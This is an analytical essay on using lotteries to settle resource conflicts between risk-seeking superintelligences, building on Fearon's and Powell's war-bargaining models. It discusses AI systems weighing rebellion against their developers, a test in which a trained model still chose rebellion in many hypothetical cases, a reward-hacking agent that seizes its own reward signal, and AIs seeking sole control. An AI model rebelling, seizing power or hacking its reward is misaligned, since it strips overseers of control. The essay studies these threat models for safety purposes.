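# Settling conflict between risk-seeking superintelligences by lottery, and making the loser accept the result

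## War as a costly gamble, and agents that prefer gambles

A lottery settlement is an agreement to let a random draw decide which of two parties gets something they might otherwise fight over. The idea comes from the study of war and has since come up in discussions of how two superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, might deal with each other if both wanted the same resources. They would have good reason not to fight, because war would destroy part of what they want. The obvious alternative is a fixed split, which divides the resources between them with no chance involved.

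Fixed splits suit parties who would rather have a sure share than gamble for the whole, but AI systems may not have that preference. If two systems both prefer to gamble, each may reject every fixed split and choose war, which is also a gamble. A lottery with the same odds would let them gamble without the destruction of war. But the loser, having just lost everything, would have little reason to honour the result. The proposal therefore needs to explain which agents would want such a lottery and, which is harder, how to enforce the result.

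### How agents rank gambles

Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that any agent whose choices between gambles meet four consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. These conditions do not restrict the shape of the utility function.

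The argument below depends on the shape of an agent's utility function. Each outcome is a share *x* of some stock of resources, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and the utility of nothing is set at 0 and of everything at 1. A 50 percent chance of everything, and otherwise nothing, then has an expected utility of 0.5 for every agent. The utility of a sure half depends on the agent's curve between those endpoints.

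| Utility of share *x* | Utility of a sure half | Expected utility of a 50% chance of everything | Sure share worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* (concave) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 25% |
| *x* (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| *x*² (convex) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 71% |

With the square-root curve, each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, so the agent is risk-averse and would trade the coin flip for any sure share above 25 percent. The linear agent is risk-neutral. It cares only about the average, so it is indifferent between the flip and a sure 50 percent. With the squared curve, each extra unit adds more utility than the one before, so the agent is risk-seeking and will not give up the flip for a sure share below 71 percent.

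People are mostly risk-averse about money, so convex agents are hard to picture. Mako Yass (2024), in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, suggests that if people were convex, they might meet to pool everything they own and give it to one member chosen at random. Everyone would take part willingly, knowing that all but one would leave with nothing.

### Fearon's bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states ever fight. Both sides know before a war that they will lose something by fighting, and they could avoid those losses by settling the dispute beforehand.

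His model has two states, A and B, that dispute an outcome *x* between 0 and 1, which can be thought of as A's share of the territory between them. A wants *x* close to 1 and B wants it close to 0. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. Fighting lowers A's utility by *cA* and B's by *cB*, both positive. A's war value, its expected utility from fighting, is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *cA* = *p* − *cA*. B's war value is 1 − *p* − *cB*.

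Suppose both sides are risk-neutral, so that a settlement *x* is worth *x* to A and 1 − *x* to B. A prefers the settlement to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *cA*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *cB*, which means *x* is less than *p* + *cB*. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB* to war. The width of this bargaining range is *cA* + *cB*, the total cost of the war, so the range exists if war has any cost at all.

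In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. The fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so neither will accept less than $30, and every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

The costs of war in this model are relative to the value of the prize. Fearon points out that two states with little to win from each other therefore have high costs, even if a war between them would do little damage. When agents contest something enormous, ordinary military expense is almost nothing relative to the prize, so the bargaining range stays wide only if the war would damage the prize itself.

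The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory and that the sides do not disagree about it too much. If each player in the example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. The result also assumes that the stake can be divided. Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often a real obstacle, because states can add side-payments, take turns or randomize. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

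He also assumes that neither side is risk-seeking. His reason is that a leader who liked such risks would resemble a compulsive gambler, ready to accept one bet after another until the expected result was the end of the state and the regime. Leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, so Fearon thinks few can have had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception. (Robert Powell later replied that even risk-seeking states have something better than war open to them, a lottery with the war's own odds.)

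The $100 example shows what can happen without this assumption. The odds are still even and the cost of fighting is still 0.2, on a scale where the whole $100 counts as 1, so each side's war value is still 0.3. Two agents with the square-root curve would each settle for as little as $9, which makes the bargaining range wider than before. Two agents with the squared curve would each insist on about $55, because 0.55² is roughly 0.3. Their demands total about $110, so no fixed split of the $100 satisfies both, and they fight if fixed splits are the only option.

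A high enough cost would still keep them at peace. At even odds, both sides would accept an equal split if fighting cost each of them 0.25 or more. Uneven odds also help. With the cost at 0.2 again, fixed splits fail only when A's chance of winning is between about 28 and 72 percent. Outside that range, the weaker side expects so little from war that it will accept a small share, and the stronger side can have most of the stake for certain. The danger arises when both sides have convex utility, the odds are fairly even and the cost of war is small relative to the stake.

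Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He argues that the structure of the game between the parties matters more than their make-up, which would also justify applying the model to two AI systems. He adds that if one party is vastly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, and a strategic model then explains little. The causes of war that worry him are disagreement about capabilities, shifts in power and the lack of shared conventions for limiting violence, and he does not include a preference for gambling. However, Fearon's reason for ruling out that preference is weaker for AI systems than for heads of state, since nobody knows what preferences AI systems will have.

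### Goals that would make an AI risk-seeking

An AI system might want resources only as a means to something else, such as proofs, paperclips, or a particular arrangement of the galaxy. Its utility over resources then depends on how it values the final product and how efficiently it can turn resources into that product. Either factor can make its utility convex in resources.

An agent can prefer a gamble to a sure share if its goal has a threshold. For example, a system might want to complete one gigantic project that needs more than half of all resources, and have no use for an unfinished one. Any share below the threshold is worth 0 to it and any share above is worth 1, so a sure half is worth 0 while a coin flip for everything is worth 0.5. Its utility curve is not convex along its whole length, because past the threshold it gains nothing from extra resources and would refuse any gamble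 that risked dropping it back. Two agents with thresholds can also share peacefully if their thresholds add up to no more than the whole, but not if each needs, say, 60 percent, the figure in an example by the computer engineer Wei Dai.

Increasing returns to scale give a smoother curve. If doubling the resources more than doubles the output, then an agent that values output linearly will value resources convexly. A commenter on Yass's essay observes that industrial systems often behave this way as they grow. The essay itself gives a more extreme example, a system that has seized control of its own reward signal and cares only about how large a number it can store there. Every extra bit of memory doubles the largest possible number, so utility doubles with each unit of resources. Such an agent would bet all it has on a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten more units, because ten doublings multiply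 its utility by 1,024. In an accompanying short story, such an agent has the whole world except one house, and it risks everything on a plan to take that house with a one-in-eighty-billion chance of success.

There is also a strong reason to expect concave agents. An agent with several projects does the best one first, then the next best, so later resources go to less valuable uses. Yass calls this reason highly general but declines to predict which kind of agent AI development will produce. Engineers might, for instance, raise the rewards for late, small improvements to keep a learning system working after the easy gains are gone, which could push towards convexity. A later commenter in the same discussion thinks that unlikely, partly because a system rewarded more for late discoveries would learn to delay them. Economies of scale may also run out. An agent that has exhausted them can still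 build the same factory again around another star, which gives constant returns and therefore linear utility.

The most extreme case is a goal that only one side can achieve. If two systems each want to be the sole power in the region they can reach, a share of it is worth nothing to either, and only a chance of getting all of it has value. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe nearly this case in a draft on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They model rival AI systems as expected-utility maximizers and argue that a system would value a victorious attack far more than leaving its rival alone, and leaving it alone somewhat more than a failed attack. If victory is worth 1, coexistence 0.1 and failure 0, the system attacks whenever its chance of success exceeds 10 percent. If failure is no worse than coexistence, it attacks whenever it has any chance of success.

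Part of the gap between these numbers comes from the threat of future conflict rather than from convex utility. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rank coexistence low partly because the rival may interfere later, or overtake the first system and attack it. A settlement that credibly removed this threat would raise the value of coexistence, and an agent that had seemed to prefer gambles might then be content with a share. This remedy would not work for an agent that wants sole control for its own sake.

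An agent can have limitless ambition without preferring gambles, though the two are often confused. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) gives the standard example of a system that wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate. This system is risk-neutral in resources. If it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe, and failure would leave it with nothing, it will accept any sure offer of more than half the universe. Two such systems that make different products and have an even chance of beating each other would be indifferent between a fair lottery and an equal split. If war used up or destroyed any resources, there would also be a range of fixed splits that both prefer to fighting. The case for a lottery therefore depends on either agents whose utility is convex in resources or a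 stake that the sides cannot divide.

Another doubt is whether convex agents like Fearon's gambler would last long enough to matter. A commenter on Yass's essay argues that they would not: a convex AI would keep staking everything until it almost certainly had nothing, so a powerful one would be very rare. An agent that goes double or nothing ten times at even odds has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. But it needs someone to bet against, as another commenter notes, and opportunities to win a great deal by risking everything may not come up often. The argument applies best to agents that have already made many bets. It is much weaker for a system that acquired its goals in training, grew powerful while there was nobody worth gambling with, and then met a single rival of similar strength.

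### What present AI models show

Researchers have begun to measure risk attitudes in large language models. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between two lotteries, one riskier than the other, with stated payoffs and probabilities. They used such choices both to profile the models' risk attitudes and to change them.

The results differ from model to model. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave people and models the same betting task and fitted a statistical model to their choices. A GPT model and Gemini were more risk-averse than the human players, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second OpenAI model were strongly risk-seeking. All the language models also distorted probabilities more than people did, which can lead to odd bets regardless of the shape of the utility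 function. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had models imitate human survey respondents. ChatGPT 4o gave more cautious answers than o1-mini, and switching between English and Chinese changed both models' apparent attitudes to risk.

Newer work finds more consistency in models' attitudes to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most of the models tested behaved consistently within each task, and that most stayed more or less cautious relative to the others across very different tasks. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that, besides whether a model has a stable tendency, one would want to know whether it adjusts when the risks change.

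These findings are weak evidence about superintelligences. The tests record how a model answers questions about gambles, mostly small ones. A superintelligence's attitude to half a galaxy would depend on its final goals and the technology it has for serving them, which the tests don't measure. At most, the findings count against assuming that AI systems are cautious by default, since some current models lean towards risk in at least one task.

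Developers might instead choose an AI's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier series of reports, examined which attitudes to risk AI agents should have and warned of the harm reckless ones could do. The research organisation Forethought has since published the most detailed proposal, in which Thornley and MacAskill want companies to train AI systems towards the utility function *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*), where *w* is the system's wealth and *α* sets how risk-averse it is. Utility never exceeds 1, so beyond a certain point even vast gains in wealth add almost nothing to it.

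Their example sets *α* to 0.01 and measures wealth in dollars. A system can rebel against its developers with a 50 percent chance of gaining practically everything, or cooperate with a 51 percent chance that the developers pay what they promised. Rebellion has an expected utility of about 0.5, and cooperation has 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), where *x* is the payment. The system does better by cooperating once the payment reaches roughly $394, whereas an agent whose utility is linear in wealth would demand most of the universe.

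Their concern is rebellion against humans, but the bargaining model also implies that two rival AI systems with this utility function would always have fixed splits that both preferred to war, so they would not need a lottery. To produce such agents, Forethought suggests, among other methods, offering systems real choices in training (say, between a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10), rewarding the cautious answers, and letting the systems keep and spend what they win.

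It is an open question whether caution learned on small gambles would persist when the prize is a world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) ran a first test in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical choices between cooperating for a modest payment and rebelling for a prize far larger than the world economy. The model chose to cooperate about 2 percent of the time before training, and afterwards about 70 percent of the time with the best methods and 39 percent with the weakest. Rebellion had the higher expected payoff in these questions, so a risk-neutral agent would have chosen it too, and the 2 percent figure is not evidence that the untrained model was risk-seeking. Even with the best methods, the trained model still chose rebellion in nearly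 a third of cases, and the test measured only its answers about an imaginary prize.

Thornley and MacAskill also think an intelligent system would not reason its way out of the risk aversion its developers gave it. An agent with their utility function meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so it has no inconsistency to repair, and nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. The argument is good, but it applies equally to risk-seeking agents. An agent with the squared utility curve over a finite stock of resources meets the same conditions. If training or accident produced a risk-seeking superintelligence, greater intelligence would give it no reason to change.

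*Risk-Averse AIs* also acknowledges that its proposal works only when the system thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling, and that an extremely powerful system might be nearly certain of success. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the paper wrote that it would be surprising if anything like current techniques could make risk aversion carry over to superintelligence. The reply was that the paper's authors were unsure whether this was possible, but thought the chances were good enough to justify trying.

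## Why a lottery can beat both war and a fixed split

### A worked example

Suppose two equally strong AI systems, A and B, want the same stock of resources. Both have the squared utility curve, so each values a share *x* at *x*². If they fight, each has an even chance of winning. The war destroys 20 percent of the resources, and the winner takes everything that remains.

The winner of a war ends up with 0.8 of the original stock, which is worth 0.8² = 0.64. Each side wins half the time, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 to each. An equal split is worth 0.5² = 0.25 to each, so both sides would rather fight.

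An unequal split does not help. A side prefers peace only if its share is worth more than 0.32 to it, which requires a share above √0.32, or about 0.566. Both sides cannot get that much, because two such shares add up to about 1.13 and there is only 1 to divide. If B offered A 56.6 percent, B would keep 43.4 percent, worth about 0.19 to it, and would do better by fighting.

If they instead flip a coin for the whole stock, nothing is destroyed and each side has an even chance of getting all of it. That chance is worth 0.5 to each side, compared with the 0.32 they expect from war and the 0.25 they would get from an equal split.

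The coin does not have to be fair. A lottery that gives A everything with probability *q* is worth *q* to A and 1 − *q* to B. A prefers it to war if *q* is above 0.32, and B prefers it if 1 − *q* is above 0.32. Any lottery that gives A between a 32 and a 68 percent chance of winning therefore beats war for both.

These figures differ a little from those in the $100 example because Fearon subtracts the cost of war from each side's utility whether it wins or loses. Here the damage comes out of the resources, so only the winner bears it. This makes war more tempting for a weak side, so fixed splits fail whenever A's chance of winning is between about 9 and 91 percent, rather than 28 and 72.

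### When a fixed split becomes possible

If war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, fighting is worth 0.5 × (1 − *d*)² to each side, so each needs a share of at least (1 − *d*)/√2 to do as well in peace. The two shares can't total more than 1, so a split can satisfy both sides only if *d* is at least 1 − 1/√2, or about 29.3 percent. At that level, both sides are indifferent between war and an equal split. If war destroys 40 percent, it is worth 0.18 to each side, and both prefer any split that gives each more than about 42.4 percent.

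Curves that bend more sharply raise this threshold, but at even odds it never passes 50 percent. If war destroys half the resources, the winner gets only the half that an equal split would have guaranteed it, so no agent that wants resources would choose an even chance of winning a war over the split.

Agents that are only slightly risk-seeking may still agree to share. Florida State University's *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of mathematics lecture notes, applies Fearon's model to utility curves of the form *x*^*ρ*, where an exponent *ρ* above 1 means the agent is risk-seeking. In the notes' example, A has a 40 percent chance of winning, and war reduces each side's utility by 0.2. With an exponent of 1.5, both sides still prefer peace if A gets between about 34 and 46 percent. With an exponent of 2, no split satisfies both. In the earlier example of A and B, where war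 destroys 20 percent of the resources, no split satisfies both once the exponent passes about 1.47.

The table keeps the even odds and the 20 percent destruction and changes only the curve.

| Utility of share *x* | Value of war to each side | Smallest share each would accept | Fixed splits that beat war for both (A's share) | Lotteries that beat war for both (A's chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* (concave) | 0.45 | 20% | 20% to 80% | 45% to 55% |
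| *x* (linear) | 0.40 | 40% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| *x*² (convex) | 0.32 | 57% | none | 32% to 68% |

As the utility curve becomes more convex, the range of acceptable splits shrinks and the range of acceptable lotteries grows. More convex agents gain more from replacing war with a lottery because they value the last units of the stock most, and the winner of a war has to do without them. If the winner loses 20 percent of the resources, its utility falls by about 11 percent with the square-root curve and 36 percent with the squared curve.

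Convex agents would also choose a lottery over splits they find acceptable. If each agent values a share *x* at *x*², a 70/30 split is worth 0.49 to A and 0.09 to B, while a lottery for everything with 70/30 odds is worth 0.7 and 0.3. Both agents prefer a lottery with matching odds to any such split, because *x*² is less than *x* whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. Even if each agent held half, both would want to stake their halves on a coin flip.

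If war would destroy 40 percent of the resources, neither side would gain by breaking an equal split to fight an evenly matched war, since the split is worth 0.25 to each side and the war only 0.18. Both would still rather flip a coin for everything, but the loser would be left with nothing and would therefore have reason to fight.

### Powell's costless lottery

A lottery's advantage over war does not depend on the squared curve. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general argument, which starts from a stake that the sides cannot divide.

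Two states, A and B, want a territory that only one of them can have. If they fight, A gets it with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of its value. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If they instead agree to a lottery with the same odds, it is worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B. Both do better than in the war, and their combined gain is the value that the fighting would have destroyed. In the earlier example of A and B, war destroys 20 percent of the resources but 36 percent of their value to the winner, so war is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.36) = 0.32 to each side, as before.

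Real conflicts may involve a long series of offers, threats and battles, with different damage depending on who wins. Powell shows that this makes no difference if both sides know the same relevant facts and so assign the same probabilities to each ending. A has some overall probability of winning, *pA*, and an expected loss of value if it does, *dA*, so the conflict is worth *pA*(1 − *dA*) to A. A lottery that A wins with probability *pA*, with no loss of value, is worth *pA*. The same comparison holds for B, so both prefer the lottery as long as each would expect to lose some value even if it won the conflict.

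Powell calls a lottery with the same odds as the war the equivalent costless lottery. If A would have won the war, it wins the lottery and receives the whole stock rather than what the war would have left of it. If A would have lost the war, it loses the lottery and receives nothing in either case. A therefore never does worse with the lottery and sometimes does better. Because the odds are the same, this holds even if A likes taking risks. The argument assumes only that A prefers an undamaged prize to a damaged one.

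The argument therefore also covers cautious agents, though they would usually have a better option than a lottery. If each of two agents has utility equal to the square root of its share, a fair lottery for the whole gives each an expected utility of 0.5, and an equal split gives each 0.71. A lottery that avoids the destruction of war shows that some agreement is better for them than war, but they would choose the split.

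Some wars end in stalemate or partition. Powell's definition covers these wars because the equivalent lottery gives each possible outcome the same probability as the war does. Suppose A and B each have a 40 percent chance of winning everything that survives the war, and there is a 20 percent chance of a stalemate that leaves each with half of it. With the squared curve and 20 percent destruction, this war is worth about 0.29 to each side. The equivalent lottery has the same three outcomes but divides the undamaged stock, so it is worth 0.45 to each.

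The lottery's advantage over war can vanish for threshold agents. Suppose two such agents each need 60 percent of the resources. If war destroys 20 percent, the winner still has 80 percent, which is enough. War and a fair lottery are then both worth 0.5 to each agent, so neither has a reason to prefer the lottery. Powell's proof avoids this case because it measures destruction by the value lost, and here the winner loses no value. In practice, nobody could be sure that the damage would stop at 20 percent. Any chance that it would exceed 40 percent, leaving even the winner with too little, would make the lottery better again.

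Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute. If the two parties have roughly the same chances before an arbitrator as they would in court, both save money by going to arbitration. But this works only if the ruling is binding, so that the loser can't ignore it or go to court anyway. Powell concludes that neither a taste for risk nor an indivisible stake explains a war by itself. Both are commitment problems, in which both sides would do better with an agreement than with war, but at least one will later gain by breaking it.

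### The disagreement between Fearon and Powell

Fearon guaranteed a bargaining range only for states that are not risk-seeking and can divide what they are contesting. Powell says that a range always exists if fighting is costly. The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of settlement. Fearon's proof covers fixed outcomes, the points on a line from 0 to 1, while Powell also counts procedures that pick an outcome at random. In the example of A and B, no point on the line satisfies both sides, but every lottery between 32 and 68 percent does, as Powell's argument implies.

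Powell credits part of the idea to a 1995 passage in which Fearon suggested that states could settle an indivisible issue by random allocation, and to a discussion by the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner in *War and the State*, then an unpublished manuscript. Fearon had raised the worry about risk-seeking states but did not apply his suggestion to them in that passage. Powell also thanks him for pointing out, in private correspondence, that the argument extends to such states.

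Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how to classify the causes of war. Fearon treats indivisibility as a third possible explanation, logically sound but less convincing than private information and commitment problems. Powell removes it from the list. Other political scientists had given it more weight. Ron Hassner argued that people often see sacred places as indivisible, and Monica Toft attributed ethnic violence to indivisible territory. Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over such things, but he denies that this explains why they fight when they could draw lots. But lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare still list indivisible goods as one of three rationalist causes of war, beside uncertainty and shifting power.

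Fearon doubts that issues are truly indivisible, because princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. When states cannot make such deals, he thinks domestic politics is usually the cause. Before the Franco-Prussian War, for example, two dynasties had rival candidates for the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have taken turns as king, but this would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home. Two AI systems might have no public to satisfy, and then they would not face this obstacle to a lottery.

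However, most of the methods Fearon suggests for dealing with an indivisible stake are useless to agents whose utility is convex in all resources. A side-payment in resources only produces a different fixed split. Taking turns with the whole stock gives each side about half of its output over time, which is also a split for an agent that cares about its total output. Of these methods, only randomizing gives each side a chance of getting everything. If agents are instead risk-neutral or risk-averse about whatever they can transfer to each other, compensation may settle a dispute over an indivisible prize without a lottery.

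The disagreement also affects how to prevent a war. If risk-seeking agents had no agreement that both preferred to fighting, the only ways to keep the peace would be to change their preferences or make war more destructive. If they have such an agreement but can't trust each other to keep it, they need a way to enforce it.

Openness alone would not prevent war. In the standard models, war happens because each side hides its strength or resolve, and if the facts were known, one side would always prefer to buy the other off. Powell objects that some states seem to fight because they have learned the facts. He cites Britain in 1939, which grew more confident about what Hitler wanted and less willing to give it to him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the East. Powell does not attribute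 this to a taste for risk, but A and B would be in a similar position if they considered only fixed splits. If each inspected the other completely, it would learn that its rival would not settle for less than 56.6 percent.

### Limits of the argument

Like Fearon's result, the argument assumes that the two sides do not disagree too much about the odds of the war and that neither values fighting for its own sake. Fearon makes the same exception when he says that war is always wasteful in hindsight unless states enjoy it as a "consumption good". In the example of A and B, a fair lottery is worth 0.18 more than war to each side, so a side that got more than 0.18 of extra utility from fighting would refuse it, though better odds could persuade that side to accept. Avoiding the war gains the two sides 0.36 in total, so some lottery will suit both as long as their combined enjoyment of fighting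 is worth less than that. A wish to see the rival suffer would have the same effect as enjoying the fighting, because a peaceful lottery would not satisfy it either.

An agent might also care how the final allocation is reached. It might think that the stronger side deserves to win, or have a rule against gambling with anything important. Expected utility theory can describe such an agent, but only by treating "won by force" and "won by lottery" as different outcomes, each with its own utility. The lottery then no longer offers the agent the same outcomes as the war at the same odds, so comparing the two no longer shows that the lottery is better for everyone.

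The hardest condition to meet may be that the lottery has to settle everything the war would. In the bargaining game Powell starts from, the winner of a war takes all the territory and eliminates its opponent. A lottery that transfers the resources but leaves the loser in existence gives the winner less, because the loser might recover and attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rank coexistence low for the same reason. Suppose this threat reduces the prize's value by a fraction *r*. The fair lottery is then worth 0.5 × (1 − *r*) to each side, which is less than the war value of 0.32 once *r* exceeds 36 percent. To fully replace the war, the lottery would have to leave the loser about as harmless as a defeat would have.

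## Setting the odds and holding a fair draw

Before A and B can hold a lottery, they must agree on its odds and find a coin that neither can rig. The odds were easy to set in the earlier example because both sides knew they were equally strong. Real rivals know things about their own forces that the other side does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

### How claimed chances can add up to more than 1

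Fearon borrows the economist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. If two rational agents disagree about who would win a war, each must know something the other doesn't, such as a battle plan, a secret weapon or what an ally will do. The principle assumes that both had the same expectations before seeing any evidence, which may not be true of two AI systems trained by different developers.

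Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to about 1.5. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japanese ones, and it knew how far a decade of reforms had improved its largely untested army. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar made no real concessions because he did not expect Japan to dare attack.

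Two sides can disagree to some extent in this way and still both prefer a lottery to war. In the example of A and B, war destroys 36 percent of the prize's value to the winner. A side that expects to win with probability *p* therefore values the war at 0.64*p* and will accept any lottery that gives it a better chance than that. If A's estimate of its own chances is *p* and B's is *r*, some lottery satisfies both as long as 0.64*p* + 0.64*r* is less than 1, so their estimates can add up to nearly 1.56. If Russia and Japan had faced the same losses, both would have preferred a lottery that gave Russia a 64 to 68 percent chance of winning over going to war. A less destructive war leaves less room for disagreement. If it destroyed 5 percent of the value, no lottery would satisfy two sides whose estimates added up to more than about 1.05.

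Even when a suitable lottery exists, the sides may fail to agree on it. Suppose B may have a hidden weapon that raises its chance of winning a war from 50 to 80 percent, and A has to propose odds that B can only accept or reject. War is worth 0.32 to B without the weapon and 0.51 with it. If A offers B slightly more than a 51 percent chance, B accepts in either case and A is left with about 0.49. If A offers slightly more than 32 percent, B accepts if it has no weapon, and A gets about 0.68. If B has the weapon, it refuses, and they fight a war worth only 0.13 to A. The lower offer is better for A whenever it thinks the weapon is less than about 35 percent likely, so A then knowingly risks war to get better odds. Fearon proves a similar result for states that divide territory.

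B cannot remove the risk by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would also gain from saying so if it had none. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Signals that a weaker side could not afford are easier to believe. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilizing troops, which are expensive and can themselves increase the risk of war.

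### Disclosure to a trusted party

If agents could prove their strength without giving anything up, it would not stay secret for long. The strongest would prove it to get better odds, and rivals would conclude that any agent that stayed silent was weaker. The next strongest would then have a reason to prove its strength too, and so would each weaker agent in turn.

This reasoning fails when the proof is expensive or destroys the advantage. It would be hard to convince a rival that an atomic bomb works without detonating one, and even harder to do so without helping the rival build its own. Revealing a flaw in the enemy's software is worse, because the enemy can fix it once it learns where to look. Japan had the same problem in 1904. Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have made the plan fail.

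A and B might instead disclose everything to a trusted assessor, perhaps a system they built and inspected together, which would tell them only the odds. But the odds alone can reveal that one side has a secret. If A expects certain victory and the assessor reports a 50 percent chance, A learns that B is hiding something and can start searching for it. To prevent this, both sides could commit to the lottery before they hear its odds. A would then discover that B had a secret weapon only after committing to a lottery whose odds accounted for it, much as it would in a war.

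A would still have to be willing to sign. Suppose A is certain to win a war unless B has a hidden weapon, which would make the odds even, and A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B has one. If A signs now, its expected value from the lottery is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it first finds and disables any such weapon, the assessor will give it a 100 percent chance. A therefore prefers to search first, unless the search would reduce its payoff by more than 0.25 or would often fail. B can foresee this, so if it has the weapon, it has a reason to attack while the weapon still works. A war now is worth 0.32 to B, and a war after the search is worth nothing.

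An assessor would help most when neither side can gain much by waiting. If B's hidden advantage is a way to cheat on agreements, the assessor would miss it, because B will not disclose it to a body meant to set up an agreement.

### Simulated and small-scale wars

Another proposal is to let a contest that resembles the war decide who gets everything. A and B could simulate the war in detail and accept the simulated result. Or they could fight a real war over 1 percent of the resources and give the winner the rest. If a war destroys a fifth of the resources being fought over, the smaller war would destroy 0.2 percent of the total.

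Such a contest is itself the draw, so the sides do not have to agree on the odds beforehand. Suppose A and B each think they have a 90 percent chance of winning the war. Each will then insist on at least a 57.6 percent chance of winning a toss of a weighted coin, and no coin can give both sides that. But each side values a contest that would have the same winner as the war at 0.9, and the war itself at 0.576. Powell's comparison between war and a lottery with the same odds therefore works for each side separately, even though at least one of them is wrong about its chances.

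The contest's usefulness depends on how closely it resembles the war. For a simulation, each side would have to describe its forces honestly, which brings back the problem of disclosure, and a side could submit designs for weapons that don't work. The simulation would also have to predict what both sides would decide during the war. For superintelligences, the only accurate way may be to run a copy of each, and neither is likely to give its rival's simulator a complete copy of itself.

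A real war over a small stake avoids these problems because it tests whether the weapons work. Fearon notes that states may sometimes choose war because they have no other credible way to show their strength. However, the winner of a small war might lose a large one. Deep reserves matter less in a short fight, and using a weapon that disables the enemy's whole communications network might start the wider war. With everything at stake, both sides would also commit as much force as the rules allowed. The limits on force would then largely determine the odds, so A and B would have to bargain over those limits instead.

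A secret weapon makes the small war riskier for its owner. If B uses the weapon and wins, A has seen it and can prepare a defence before deciding whether to honour the result. If B holds it back, B fights at less than its true strength. Unless B is confident that A will accept defeat, B may prefer to save the weapon for the full war.

### Would the lottery reward an arms race?

If the lottery's odds follow military strength, each side can improve its odds by building weapons before the draw. The lottery rewards this more than a war would, because war damages the prize. One more percentage point of winning chance is worth a full point in the lottery but only 0.64 points in the war.

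A standard economic model of contests gives a rough estimate of the waste. Suppose A spends *a* on weapons and B spends *b*, both measured in the same units as utility, and A's chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If winning is worth *V*, A's expected gain is *Va*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. A stops adding weapons when one more unit of spending would raise its expected winnings by no more than one unit, which happens when *Vb*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. B faces the same calculation, so each spends *V*/4. *V* is 0.64 for the war and 1 for the lottery, so each spends 0.16 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

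| How the dispute is settled | Value to each side with no arms race | Each side's spending on weapons | Value to each side after the arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Lottery with odds that follow strength | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lottery with odds fixed at 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The lottery is still better than war, but the arms race halves its advantage, from 0.18 to 0.09.

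One reply is that very capable agents would skip the race. A and B can both predict that they would end up level, so they can agree on even odds immediately and keep the resources they would have used. In general, they would bargain based on the strength each could reach. An agent that could build a weapon able to destroy half the resources would get better odds without having to build it.

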